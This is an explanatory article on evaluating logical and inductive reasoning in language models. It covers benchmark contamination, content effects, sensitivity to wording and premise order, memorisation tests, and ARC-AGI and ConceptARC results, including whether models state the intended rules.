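| Deductive | 3,681 | 72.6 | 78.2 |
| Inductive | 1,214 | 78.6 | 85.6 |
| Abductive (finding the best explanation) | 961 | 77.3 | 87.7 |
| Analogical | 379 | 83.1 | 90.5 |

Scores were lowest on deduction, in the same year that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100% on short PrOntoQA problems. The models and problems were different, but a plausible reason for much of the gap is that exam questions also require reading and background knowledge, and their answer keys contain errors.

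Small differences between the models' scores mean little here. In the reported totals, DeepSeek-R1 ranks first with 81.4% and Gemini 2.0 second with 80.8%. But averaging their scores by type of reasoning, weighted by the number of questions, gives 79.4% for DeepSeek-R1 and 80.6% for Gemini 2.0, which reverses the order.

Six of the seven models beat the human average of 85.2% on questions about analysing arguments. Liu, Ding and colleagues then used the failures of a small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to select a harder subset, LogiEval-Hard, on which models averaged 38%. They see this as evidence that larger models share the small model's basic weaknesses in reasoning.

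Faulty answer keys could account for some of these failures. If 4% of the answers in the key are wrong and the small model fails 20% of the questions, up to a fifth of its failures could be errors in the key, because a capable model will usually "fail" a question with a wrong key. Larger models would "fail" these questions too. Selecting questions that models get wrong is a reasonable way to find hard ones, but someone then has to check the answers.

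Models have improved quickly on the LSAT, whose top score is 180. GPT-3.5 scored 149 and GPT-4 scored 163, while the median score among students admitted to Harvard Law School is 174. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that a model scored 180.

### Have the models seen the questions before?

Exam questions circulate online long before they become a benchmark, and the LogiQA datasets are publicly available, so a model's training data may well include the questions. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes pages that contain only the question, which may give the model some familiarity with it, from pages that also contain the answer, which the model can memorise.

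The best indirect evidence about LogiQA comes from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which gives contamination figures for AGIEval, a collection of exam questions that includes some from LogiQA and the LSAT. Meta's researchers looked for overlapping strings of words and found that 98% of AGIEval had similar text in Llama 3's training data. They estimated that this raised the three Llama 3 models' scores by 8.5 to 19.9 points.

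The estimate compares the score on the whole collection with the score on its clean part. Because 98% of the collection is contaminated, the clean part is tiny and may differ in difficulty, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. Contamination also doesn't always raise scores. Another benchmark, Natural Questions, was 52% contaminated with almost no effect on the scores. The figures also don't separate LogiQA from the rest of AGIEval.

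*DivLogicEval* (2025) describes a direct test for memorization, which checks whether GPT-3.5 can reproduce a question's incorrect option word for word. A model cannot derive the exact wording of a wrong answer by reasoning, so a match suggests that it has memorized the question. There seems to be no published test of this kind for LogiQA or FOLIO, and how much memorization inflates their scores is unknown. Another check is to test models on altered versions of the questions.

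Synthetic benchmarks largely avoid these problems because their answers are computed and their questions are fresh, but their language is limited. RuleTaker uses 101 different words, compared with 4,351 in FOLIO, and a model that handles RuleTaker's fixed templates may still misread a contract. Exam questions use realistic language, but it is harder to tell what they measure and whether the answer key is right. Synthetic problems are therefore the safer choice for testing whether a model can deduce, while exam questions give better evidence of how it will handle arguments that people actually write.

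*HyperLogic* (2026) introduces a Chinese logical reasoning benchmark whose answers come from running a program instead of from human judgement. Three leading models scored within three points of one another on five of seven existing natural-language benchmarks. On the basic version of HyperLogic, seven models ranged from 44.6% to 77.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol came first and Claude Opus 5 second with 74.2%, both at least 16 points ahead of the other five. GLM-5.3, a lower-ranked model, typically used more than twice as many tokens per question as either of them, so their lead didn't come from writing more.

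## Do answers change when the wording changes and the logic does not?

Answers often change, though much less in the best reasoning models than in models from 2022 to 2024. Researchers test this by changing something that doesn't affect a problem's logic and comparing scores on the two versions.

Here is one argument in four versions:

| Version | Argument |
|---|---|
| Believable conclusion | All cats are animals. Some animals are black. Therefore, some cats are black. |
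| Unbelievable conclusion | All cats are animals. Some animals are dogs. Therefore, some cats are dogs. |
| Nonsense words | All dorfs are plims. Some plims are quenks. Therefore, some dorfs are quenks. |
| Premises reordered | Some animals are black. All cats are animals. Therefore, some cats are black. |

The argument is invalid in every version. In the first, the black animals could all be horses, but the argument can seem valid because some cats really are black.

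A model's average score can stay nearly the same even when many of its answers change. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) described a line of people and asked who was in front of whom. They then reworded some sentences, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" became "Bob is behind Amy". GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on the original problems and 72.0% on the reworded ones, but in 32.9% of the pairs it got exactly one version right. Nearly as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. It is better to count the pairs in which both answers are correct. Checking only whether the two answers agree isn't enough, because a model that always says "yes" never changes its answer.

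### Valid or merely believable?

Psychologists call the influence of subject matter on logical judgement a content effect. In a classic experiment, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave people and several language models, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, three kinds of newly written problems.

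The easiest task asked what follows from a premise such as "puddles are bigger than seas." People and models did well, and content had no significant effect on their accuracy. On syllogisms like the one about cats, both were more accurate when the conclusion was both valid and believable, or neither. Their main error was to accept an invalid argument because its conclusion was believable.

The third kind was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, you must turn over D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break it, but most people choose D and 3. The task is easier when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show drinks and ages.

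Lampinen and colleagues required a choice of exactly two cards, so a random answer would be right one time in six. People did not score significantly above chance overall. The slowest 15% scored above chance, but only on realistic rules. The models were generally more accurate than people, and they too did better with realistic rules.

A content effect therefore doesn't show that a model lacks an ability that people reliably have. But this similarity to people doesn't make a high benchmark score better evidence of deduction, since a person who accepts the first cat argument because some cats are black isn't deducing either. Models may answer partly by deduction and partly from what they know about the world. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) cites work on the internals of language models that found mechanisms for reasoning independently of content, but entangled with world knowledge.

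The effect has become very small in some newer models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) gives these percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Logic and belief agree | Logic and belief conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0 | 35.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3 | 58.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7 | 91.8 |
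| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2 | 98.4 |

Model size alone doesn't explain the gap, since GPT-OSS-20B has far fewer parameters than the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Long written reasoning doesn't always remove it either, since Qwen3-Next Thinking, a reasoning model, still has a gap of 28 points. Scores near 100% leave little room for a gap, so one might reappear in the best models on harder syllogisms.

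A shared competition in 2026, SemEval Task 11, built the content effect into its scoring. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), it used 960 syllogisms, divided evenly by validity and believability, and this formula:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

The penalty for content effects is severe. If accuracy and content effect are both in percentage points, a system with 95% accuracy and a content effect of 2 points scores about 45, which is less than the 50 that random guessing would score with 50% accuracy and no content effect.

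### The same rules with a story added

A larger change turns bare symbols into a story. *Disentangling Logic* (Hua, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does this with ContextHub, a benchmark built from 256 logical templates. One template gives the rule "(aaa or aab) → aac" and the fact that "aac" is false, and the task is to determine whether "aab" is true. It must be false, because if "aab" were true, "aac" would be true too.

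In the abstract version, random strings such as "caunc" replace the three labels. In a version about geography, the premise is that land that uplift has raised or erosion has shaped will have tall, steep mountains, and the question is whether erosion has shaped an area that has none. Claude 3 Opus wrote the stories, and people checked samples of them.

The table gives F1 scores on the deductive problems, with the story scores averaged over nine subject areas. F1 combines the share of the correct answers that a model finds with the share of its own answers that are correct, and a perfect score is 100.

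| Level | GPT-4o: abstract | GPT-4o: stories | Llama 3.1 8B: abstract | Llama 3.1 8B: stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 82.4 | 78.3 | 84.9 |
| 2 | 98.5 | 68.3 | 51.8 | 69.6 |
| 3 | 91.7 | 53.6 | 51.5 | 55.7 |
| 4 | 83.5 | 45.6 | 45.1 | 49.0 |

Hua, Zhu and colleagues conclude that stronger models do better on abstract logic while smaller ones rely on context. Oddly, though, an 8-billion-parameter model beats GPT-4o on the stories at every level. One possible reason is that the stories don't always preserve the logic. In an example from their 2024 preprint, the conclusion of one rule is that there is "sufficient information to update the probability distribution". The question then negates a different statement, that the updated probabilities give an improved estimate. The template treats the two statements as the same, but a careful reader might not, and would then answer that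 nothing follows.

GPT-3.5 scored almost perfectly on the easier stories after training on a sample of them, so the answer key can't be very unreliable. But the training may also have taught the model how loosely to read the stories. ContextHub shows that scores on symbolic problems don't carry over to prose, but it is less clear how much of the gap comes from faulty deduction.

### Shuffling the premises and the options

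Reordering sentences is a cleaner test, since it can't change what they mean. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, adapted problems from SimpleLogic so that every query was provable, and counted an answer as correct only if the whole proof was valid. They put the rules in the order of the proof, in reverse, or in one of three shuffled orders. To control the amount of shuffling they used Kendall's tau:

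*τ* = (pairs of rules in proof order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

This is 1 for the proof's own order, −1 for the reverse, and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated. With 12 relevant rules and no distracting ones, the models proved these percentages of the queries:

| Model | Proof order | Shuffled (lowest to highest) | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5 | 76.0–84.5 | 84.0 |
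| PaLM 2-L | 88.0 | 59.5–74.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0 | 0.5–2.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5 | 0.0–0.5 | 0.5 |

The errors suggest that order matters because the models tended to use rules in the order they read them. When the next rule didn't yet apply, they often invented the missing fact. GPT-4-turbo did this in 1.5% of problems with the rules in proof order and in at least 10% in each of the other orders. People also prefer premises in a convenient order, but Chen and colleagues cite studies in which order made little difference to people on this simple kind of inference. They didn't test people on their own 12-rule problems, which would be hard to solve without paper.

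They also reordered the sentences within 220 arithmetic problems, and GPT-4-turbo's score fell from 94.1% to 85.0%. This drop probably overstates the effect of reordering, because they looked for orders that made a model fail.

In Jiang and Zhai's test, reshuffling the sentences changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. The original sentences were already in random order, so this doesn't show that the order effect has disappeared. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tested four models and still found significant effects of order on satisfiability problems. For one type of problem, shuffling helped, apparently by breaking up groups of rules that had misled the models.

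Multiple-choice questions allow a similar check, because the order of the options is irrelevant. *Exploring Self-supervised Logic-enhanced Training for Large Language Models* (2023) shuffled the options in LogiQA 2.0 and found that the scores of LLaMA, an early Meta model, varied considerably. A model that favours option A when unsure will do well if A is often correct. There seems to be no comparable published test for ReClor or for newer models on LogiQA. Scores can also change with the instructions. Jiang and Zhai cite a finding from the DivLogicEval team that GPT-3.5 scored higher on both benchmarks when told to avoid logical reasoning.

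### Memorising puzzles and learning to solve them

A model that fails an altered problem may have memorised the original, but testers rarely know what was in its training data. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) therefore trained models on a known set of puzzles and then tested them on slightly changed versions.

In these puzzles, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Alan says, "Bob is a knave," and Bob says, "We are both knights." Exactly one of them is a knight, because Bob is a knave if Alan is telling the truth and a knight if Alan is lying. Bob's statement is therefore false, so Bob is the knave and Alan is the knight.

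Now suppose Bob says, "At least one of us is a knave." That is true, so Bob is the knight and Alan the knave. The puzzle looks almost the same and the method of solving it hasn't changed, but the memorised answer is now wrong. Xie and colleagues' program changes one statement or part of one in this way, and checks that the answer is different. It can also change only the wording, for example by using unusual names or reordering the statements.

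Their memorisation score is

*A* × (1 − *C*)

where *A* is the share of puzzles the model solves and *C* is the share of those that it still solves after a change. If it solves 90 out of 100 and still solves 54 of them after the change, *C* is 0.6 and the score is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.

A model can also fail a changed puzzle because it is unreliable. If it has memorised nothing and solves any puzzle with probability *p*, its score will be about *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.25. The models scored about 0.5 on the eight-person puzzles they had trained on. Unless the changed puzzles were harder, unreliability can't explain that score, so the models must have memorised many answers.

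But the models also got better at puzzles they had never seen. Training on puzzles with one number of people generally improved accuracy on puzzles with a different number of people. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, solved almost no eight-person puzzles at first. After training on 10,000 of them, with answers but no explanations, it solved 52% of new ones. Random guessing would solve one in 256, and there are about 10²⁴ possible puzzles of this size, so recalling answers from training can't explain the result.

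Memorisation and generalisation grew together as Llama 3 8B was trained. Its memorisation score on the training puzzles rose, but it failed a smaller share of the puzzles it had solved once they were changed. Both can happen because the score also depends on how many puzzles the model solves. For instance, a model might solve 30% of puzzles and fail half of those after they are changed, then, with more training, solve 95% and fail 40% of those. It would be more consistent, but its memorisation score would have risen from 0.15 to 0.38.

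A model may recall the answer to one puzzle and reason through the next, so a model that has memorised a benchmark may still be able to solve new problems. But its score on the benchmark is a poor guide to how well it would do on them.

When one change of wording made knights lie and knaves tell the truth, the trained models' accuracy fell almost to zero. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models associate knights with honesty. A model that ignored the new definition would be solving a different puzzle, so it could reason perfectly and still give the wrong answer. This failure may therefore be a content effect rather than memorisation.

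### Judging, translating and refuting

Changing the task is another way to probe what lies behind a correct answer. Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026), in *LogicSkills*, tested three skills:

- Validity: choose which of six conclusions follow from the premises. The model must pick exactly the right set.
- Translation: turn a sentence into a logical formula. "All rough people are green" becomes ∀*x*(*Rx* → *Gx*), or "for every *x*, if *x* is rough, then *x* is green".
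- Counterexamples: describe a small world in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. For the first cat argument, a white cat and a black horse would do.

The solver Z3 checks the formulas and counterexamples, so any correct one counts. The problems on validity and translation come in English and in nonsense words borrowed from Lewis Carroll, such as "All raths are uffish". These are the percentages of correct answers, with the English score before the nonsense-word score:

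| Model | Validity | Translation | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85 / 87 | 72 / 74 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94 / 96 | 79 / 76 | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94 / 96 | 76 / 71 | 42 |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 97 / 95 | 85 / 82 | 89 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 99 / 99 | 94 / 97 | 99 |

The conventional models were good at judging validity but bad at constructing counterexamples to invalid arguments. Of their wrong counterexamples, 72.9% were well formed but didn't refute the argument, so formatting wasn't the main problem. A model can recognise a valid conclusion by deriving it, without building a counterexample, so the low counterexample scores don't prove that it was guessing about validity. But it would then have trouble ruling out the other conclusions, and 58.4% of the wrong validity answers did include the correct conclusion along with others that didn't follow.

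Training on the separate skills barely improved judgements of validity, at least in a small model. After training on 100,000 translations, Llama 3.2 3B rose from 8.3% to 95.0% on translation but only from 36.7% to 39.7% on validity. The two reasoning models did well on all three skills, which is much better evidence of logical competence than a high validity score alone.

Nonsense words made almost no difference in LogicSkills, whereas RoBERTa had done clearly worse on RuleTaker with random words. This weakness seems to have shrunk considerably since then. The result doesn't contradict the research on content effects, because the English sentences in LogicSkills are about things like monkeys kicking donkeys, and few readers have beliefs about that that could conflict with the logic.

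### What still trips up models in 2026

Models still handle some rewording poorly. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) replaced statements with logically equivalent but more obscure ones, which consistently lowered models' scores. Part of the drop may reflect added difficulty, since an obscure statement takes extra steps to interpret. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) edited logical operators without changing the correct answer, and found inconsistent behaviour in models of every size and family it tested.

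Jiang and Zhai's problems about lines of people give the most detailed evidence. Turning the sentences round lowered the scores of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning) by 9 to 11 points more than reshuffling alone did. Changing the vocabulary also lowered GPT-4.1's score, from 93.1% on the original problems, which used "in front of" and "behind", to 70.9% when the same problems used "left" and "right". It answered "yes" to 78% of the "left" and "right" questions, although "yes" was correct for only half.

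More written reasoning nearly removed the effect of turning sentences round in GPT-5.4, a model from 2026, for lines of up to 1,024 people. These are its percentages of correct answers with "in front of" and "behind":

| Reasoning effort | 4–1,024 people: original | 4–1,024 people: rewritten | 2,048 people: original | 2,048 people: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 82.6 | 67.0 | 67.5 |
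| Low | 97.7 | 96.9 | 64.5 | 53.0 |
| Medium | 99.4 | 98.8 | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| High | 99.9 | 99.4 | 94.0 | 65.0 |

With 2,048 people, the gap returned even at high effort, and the 65.0% score is only 15 points above chance. The longest problems also presented the sentences differently, so length may not be the only cause. The errors also don't show that GPT-5.4 can't follow a long chain, because the questions were always about the two people at the ends of the line, and only one sentence places each of them. If Amy is at one end, for example, "Amy is in front of Bob" is enough to show that she is at the front.

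## Does predicting the next case show that a model found the rule?

A single correct prediction doesn't show that a model found the rule, because a wrong rule often gives the right answer. Yet the most common inductive tests rely on such predictions. The model gets a few solved examples and a new case, and earns a point if it answers the new case correctly, without ever having to state the rule.

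Suppose the examples are "2 4 7 → 4" and "1 5 8 → 5". The designer's rule is "give the middle number", but "give the second-smallest number" fits just as well:

| Input | Middle number | Second-smallest number |
|---|---|---|
| 2 4 7 (example) | 4 | 4 |
| 1 5 8 (example) | 5 | 5 |
| 3 6 9 (possible test) | 6 | 6 |
| 6 9 3 (possible test) | 9 | 6 |

"3 6 9" is a poor test, because both rules earn the point, while "6 9 3" separates them. If a wrong rule agrees with the intended one on a share *q* of all new cases, it passes *k* randomly chosen tests with probability

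*q*^*k*

A rule that agrees half the time has a 50% chance of passing one test, but only about a 0.1% chance of passing ten.

### Family stories

In *CLUTRR* (2019), an early benchmark of this kind, a network trains on solved examples in the form of short stories about families. Here is a story in the same style: "Alan took his daughter Eve to the park. Her brother Bob stayed at home with his son Dave." The task is to give Dave's relation to Alan. The answer, grandson, depends on two rules that the story doesn't state: a child's sibling is also one's child, and a child's child is a grandchild.

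To make a story, a program generates a random family tree that obeys a fixed set of kinship rules and picks one relation as the answer. It then works backward from the answer to find a set of facts that prove it, and can add irrelevant facts. Templates and paraphrases by crowdworkers turn the facts into prose.

The test is inductive only for a network that has to learn the kinship rules from the solved stories. *Compositional Language Understanding with Text-based Relational Reasoning* (2018), which describes a prototype of CLUTRR, calls the task "the classic game of deducing family relations from text", and for a person or a present-day language model the task is deductive.

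Even a model that knows about families has to guess premises that the deduction depends on. *Differentiable Reasoning over Long Stories* (2022) lists CLUTRR's rules, and one of them treats a spouse's child as one's own. In real life the child could be a stepchild, but CLUTRR has no such relation, so the model has to assume, as the designers did, that families have no stepchildren.

*PBEBench* (2025), which introduces a different inductive benchmark, also reports CLUTRR scores for a range of open models. Reasoning models had a smaller lead over other models on CLUTRR than on PBEBench's own problems. This is consistent with the models already knowing CLUTRR's rules, but doesn't prove it. A designer could make the test inductive again by replacing "son" and "brother" with invented words.

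### Coloured grids

François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to test how well a solver can find an unfamiliar rule. Each task has its own rule and shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after the rule is applied. One rule might be to remove the top and bottom objects. The solver gets a new "before" grid and must produce the "after" grid with every cell correct. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, in ten colours. The rules use only basic notions such as objects, counting and simple geometry, and the solver should prefer simple combinations of these notions.

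The original tasks are now called ARC-AGI-1. In a 2024 competition, the best program solved about 54% of a private set. A pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 then reached 88% on another set at high effort. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but harder tasks. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, kept only test tasks that at least two people had solved. They reported the scores in the first row below. The other rows come from the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmarks. All scores are percentages:

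| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3, medium effort | 53.0 | 3.0 | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.2 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.0 |

Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as noise, so o3 had essentially failed ARC-AGI-2. By December 2025 the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6%, according to ARC Prize. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% less than a year later.

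Training on similar tasks probably contributed to this rise. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) warns that even carefully built fixed datasets become vulnerable to overfitting as developers collect training data for them. But memorised answers can't easily explain the results of the 2026 competition, which used private tasks. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a winning score of 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, up from 24.03% a year earlier.

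### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with 135 interactive games without instructions. The player must work out what each action does and what counts as winning. The score also depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. At launch, every leading model scored below 1%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%, as Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%*.

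An ARC-AGI-3 game has several levels, so a wrong rule that works on one level can fail on the next. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how Claude Opus 4.7 won the first level of one game in 37 actions while working from a mistaken theory that a click teleported the active character. A benchmark with only that level would have recorded a success. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus 4.7 kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

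The ARC-AGI-3 scores depend heavily on the test setup. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. An adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard setup, depending on its reasoning effort, and between 96.7% and 99.9% in the adapted one.

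Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% in November also depended on an adapted setup. The model is the same in both setups, so much of the gap between the scores probably comes from how well it can keep track of what it has learned. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) made this point in July about GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved all six levels of one game once it could retain its reasoning. No leading model had got past the first level on the official setup.

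A near-perfect score here is better evidence that a model found the rules than a correct grid is. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, which would be hard to do with the wrong rules. ARC Prize notes that the games are still much simpler than the real world because their mechanics are deterministic and their goals are fixed.

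### Asking for the rule as well

The gap between a right answer and the right rule is easiest to see when a model has to give both, as in MIRAGE, a benchmark from 2024. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, studied this gap with a simpler relative of ARC called ConceptARC. An earlier version of their study has the title *Do AI models perform human-like abstract reasoning across modalities?*

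Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, had built ten tasks for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each task has three test grids, which makes 480 problems. Beger and colleagues gave them to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, either as rows of digits that stand for colours or as images. The models had to return an output grid and state the rule in words. The team then sorted the rules by hand into three classes:

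- intended, if the rule captured the designers' idea
- unintended, if it fitted the examples in some other way
- incorrect, if it didn't fit the examples.

One task closely resembles the number puzzle above. Its examples are rows of coloured cells, with each colour represented by an arbitrary digit, and the intended rule is to output the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the digits that occur least often, sort them, and take the second smallest. This rule fits every example and happened to give the correct grid, even though the order of the digits is meaningless.

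In another task, the solver has to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude picked the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. This method gives the right answer on all of the task's test grids, so even three correct answers would not have shown that Claude was using a different rule.

The table shows the results for digits, at medium effort and with access to Python. The last four columns divide up the correct grids, in per cent:

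| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| People | 73.0 | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

About 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The human figure is the least certain because nearly a fifth of people's rules were missing or too unclear to classify. The true share could be from 7% to 26%, and is about 9% if the unclassified rules resemble the others.

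People also saw the tasks as coloured images, so they couldn't have used the order of the digits. Nobody has tested whether people who saw digits would take the same shortcuts. Beger and colleagues acknowledge this, but they are challenging the assumption that a high score on the digit version shows humanlike abstraction. The results count against that assumption, whatever people would have done with digits.

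A model's stated rule may also differ from the process that produced its grid. The rule and the grid agreed in more than 90% of the cases the team checked. That is reassuring, but a model could have reached the grid some other way and then written a rule to match.

### Right rules behind wrong grids

Accuracy can also understate how often a model finds the rule. The next table compares how often each model produced the correct grid with how often it stated the intended rule, as percentages of all 480 problems. The rule figures for digits follow from Beger and colleagues' breakdown of correct and incorrect grids.

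| Model | Digits: correct grid | Digits: intended rule | Images: correct grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 57.3 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 6.9 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 46.0 | 5.8 | 23.5 |

On images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid, and Gemini did so four times as often. They frequently misread the size of a grid or put an object slightly in the wrong place. Access to Python raised o3's accuracy on images from 5.6% to 29.2%, probably because it could use image-processing software. Grid accuracy alone therefore understates how well these models find abstract rules in pictures, because much of their difficulty was in seeing the pictures correctly.

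With digits, o3's grid accuracy was about 21 points higher than Claude's, yet the two models stated the intended rule equally often. Claude more often than o3 found the rule but failed to produce the correct grid. A few of these failures were only layout errors, since accepting grids in other formats raises Claude's accuracy from 55.0% to 59.2%.

### What the study can say about newer models

Beger and colleagues tested models from 2025, and there seems to be no similar analysis of the rules stated by late 2026 models. The 27% figure can't be assumed to apply to the newer models, because a model that solves nearly every task has less room for wrong rules, and a rough calculation shows how much less.

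Suppose a model finds the intended rule on a share *g* of tasks, and its other rules still give the correct grid with probability *q*. Even if it never makes a mistake in applying a rule, its score can't exceed *g* + (1 − *g*)*q*. Therefore

*g* ≥ (score − *q*) / (1 − *q*)

In Beger and colleagues' data for digits, o3's unintended and incorrect rules gave the correct grid in 99 of 202 problems, so *q* was about 0.49. If *q* were the same for GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-2, its score of 95.8% would mean it found the intended rule on at least 92% of the tasks. But *q* could well be higher, because a stronger model's wrong rules are probably closer to the right ones and ARC scores commonly allow two attempts per grid. If *q* were 0.9, the minimum would be 58%.

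Beger and colleagues also ran a small test on a later model, GPT-5.2, replacing the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "@". Its average accuracy over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The rules of the tasks hadn't changed, so the model must have depended partly on the digits. The scores don't show whether it used their numerical order, as Claude did, or was just more practised at reading grids of digits.

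### Testing the same rule more than once

Testing each rule on more grids makes a model less likely to pass by luck. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new tasks, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best of the eight open-weight reasoning models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93.2% of the tasks, but all ten in only 23.2%.

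A model that used partly wrong rules would produce this pattern, but so would one that found the right rules and made mistakes applying them. If the second model had a 90% chance of getting each grid right, and its errors were independent, it would solve all ten only 35% of the time.

Mondorf and colleagues also trained a network with 18 million parameters on the tasks' examples. It solved all ten test grids in 2% of the tasks when given three examples per task, and in 58.3% when given 24. The higher score was well above that of every large model, but the large models had only three examples. Extra examples rule out more wrong rules, but such a small network would probably benefit from more training data anyway.

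Another approach is to have the model use the rule in different ways. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) gave models five further jobs for each ARC-AGI-1 task: write the rule as a program, judge whether new pairs of grids follow it, invent a pair, fix a corrupted one, and work back from an output to a possible input. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 produced the correct grid for 84% to 89% of the tasks. These three models and two others completed all five jobs for only 21% to 58%.

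This also changed the ranking. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest accuracy on ordinary grids, 63.4%, but completed all five jobs 38.6% of the time, about as often as Claude Opus 4.6 (37.6%).

Part of the drop comes from requiring five successes instead of one. Beger, Yi and Mitchell therefore compared five different jobs with five repetitions of one job, on 20 tasks that GPT-5.4 had already passed. The different jobs exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials and the repetitions in 20.2%, so repetition alone would have exposed most of the failures.

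They also found that models often contradict a rule they have correctly written as a program. When the program was correct but the answer to another job was wrong, the two agreed in only 21.1% of cases. A low figure is expected, because a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer. The models also did each job in a fresh session, so a contradiction may just mean that they found the right rule in one session and missed it in another. GPT-5.4 completed all five jobs for 185 tasks in one run and 188 in the next, but for only 146 tasks in both runs.

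## Can models recover a rule when the examples are enough to fix it?

Reasoning models from early 2025 usually recovered the rule if it was very local, and usually failed if it depended on a slightly wider context. The main evidence is InductionBench, the string-rewriting benchmark from Hua and colleagues. The examples in each InductionBench problem fit only one rule, whereas those in an ARC task may fit several, so ambiguity in the examples can't explain a wrong answer on InductionBench.

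### Six pairs that settle the rule

Each problem has a hidden function that rewrites strings by replacing or deleting letters. The prompt gives the alphabet, the type of function and its window, which is the number of letters that can matter at each position. The model sees a list of inputs and outputs and must state the rules as briefly as possible.

In an input-strictly-local function, what happens to a letter depends only on that letter and the few letters just before it in the input. With a window of 2, that means the letter and the one before it. The two output-based types depend on nearby letters of the output instead, and one works through the string from the left and the other from the right.

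Suppose the alphabet is a and b, the window is 2, and the hidden rule is that a becomes b after b. The characteristic sample consists of every string of one or two letters:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| a | a |
| b | b |
| aa | aa |
| ab | ab |
| ba | bb |
| bb | bb |

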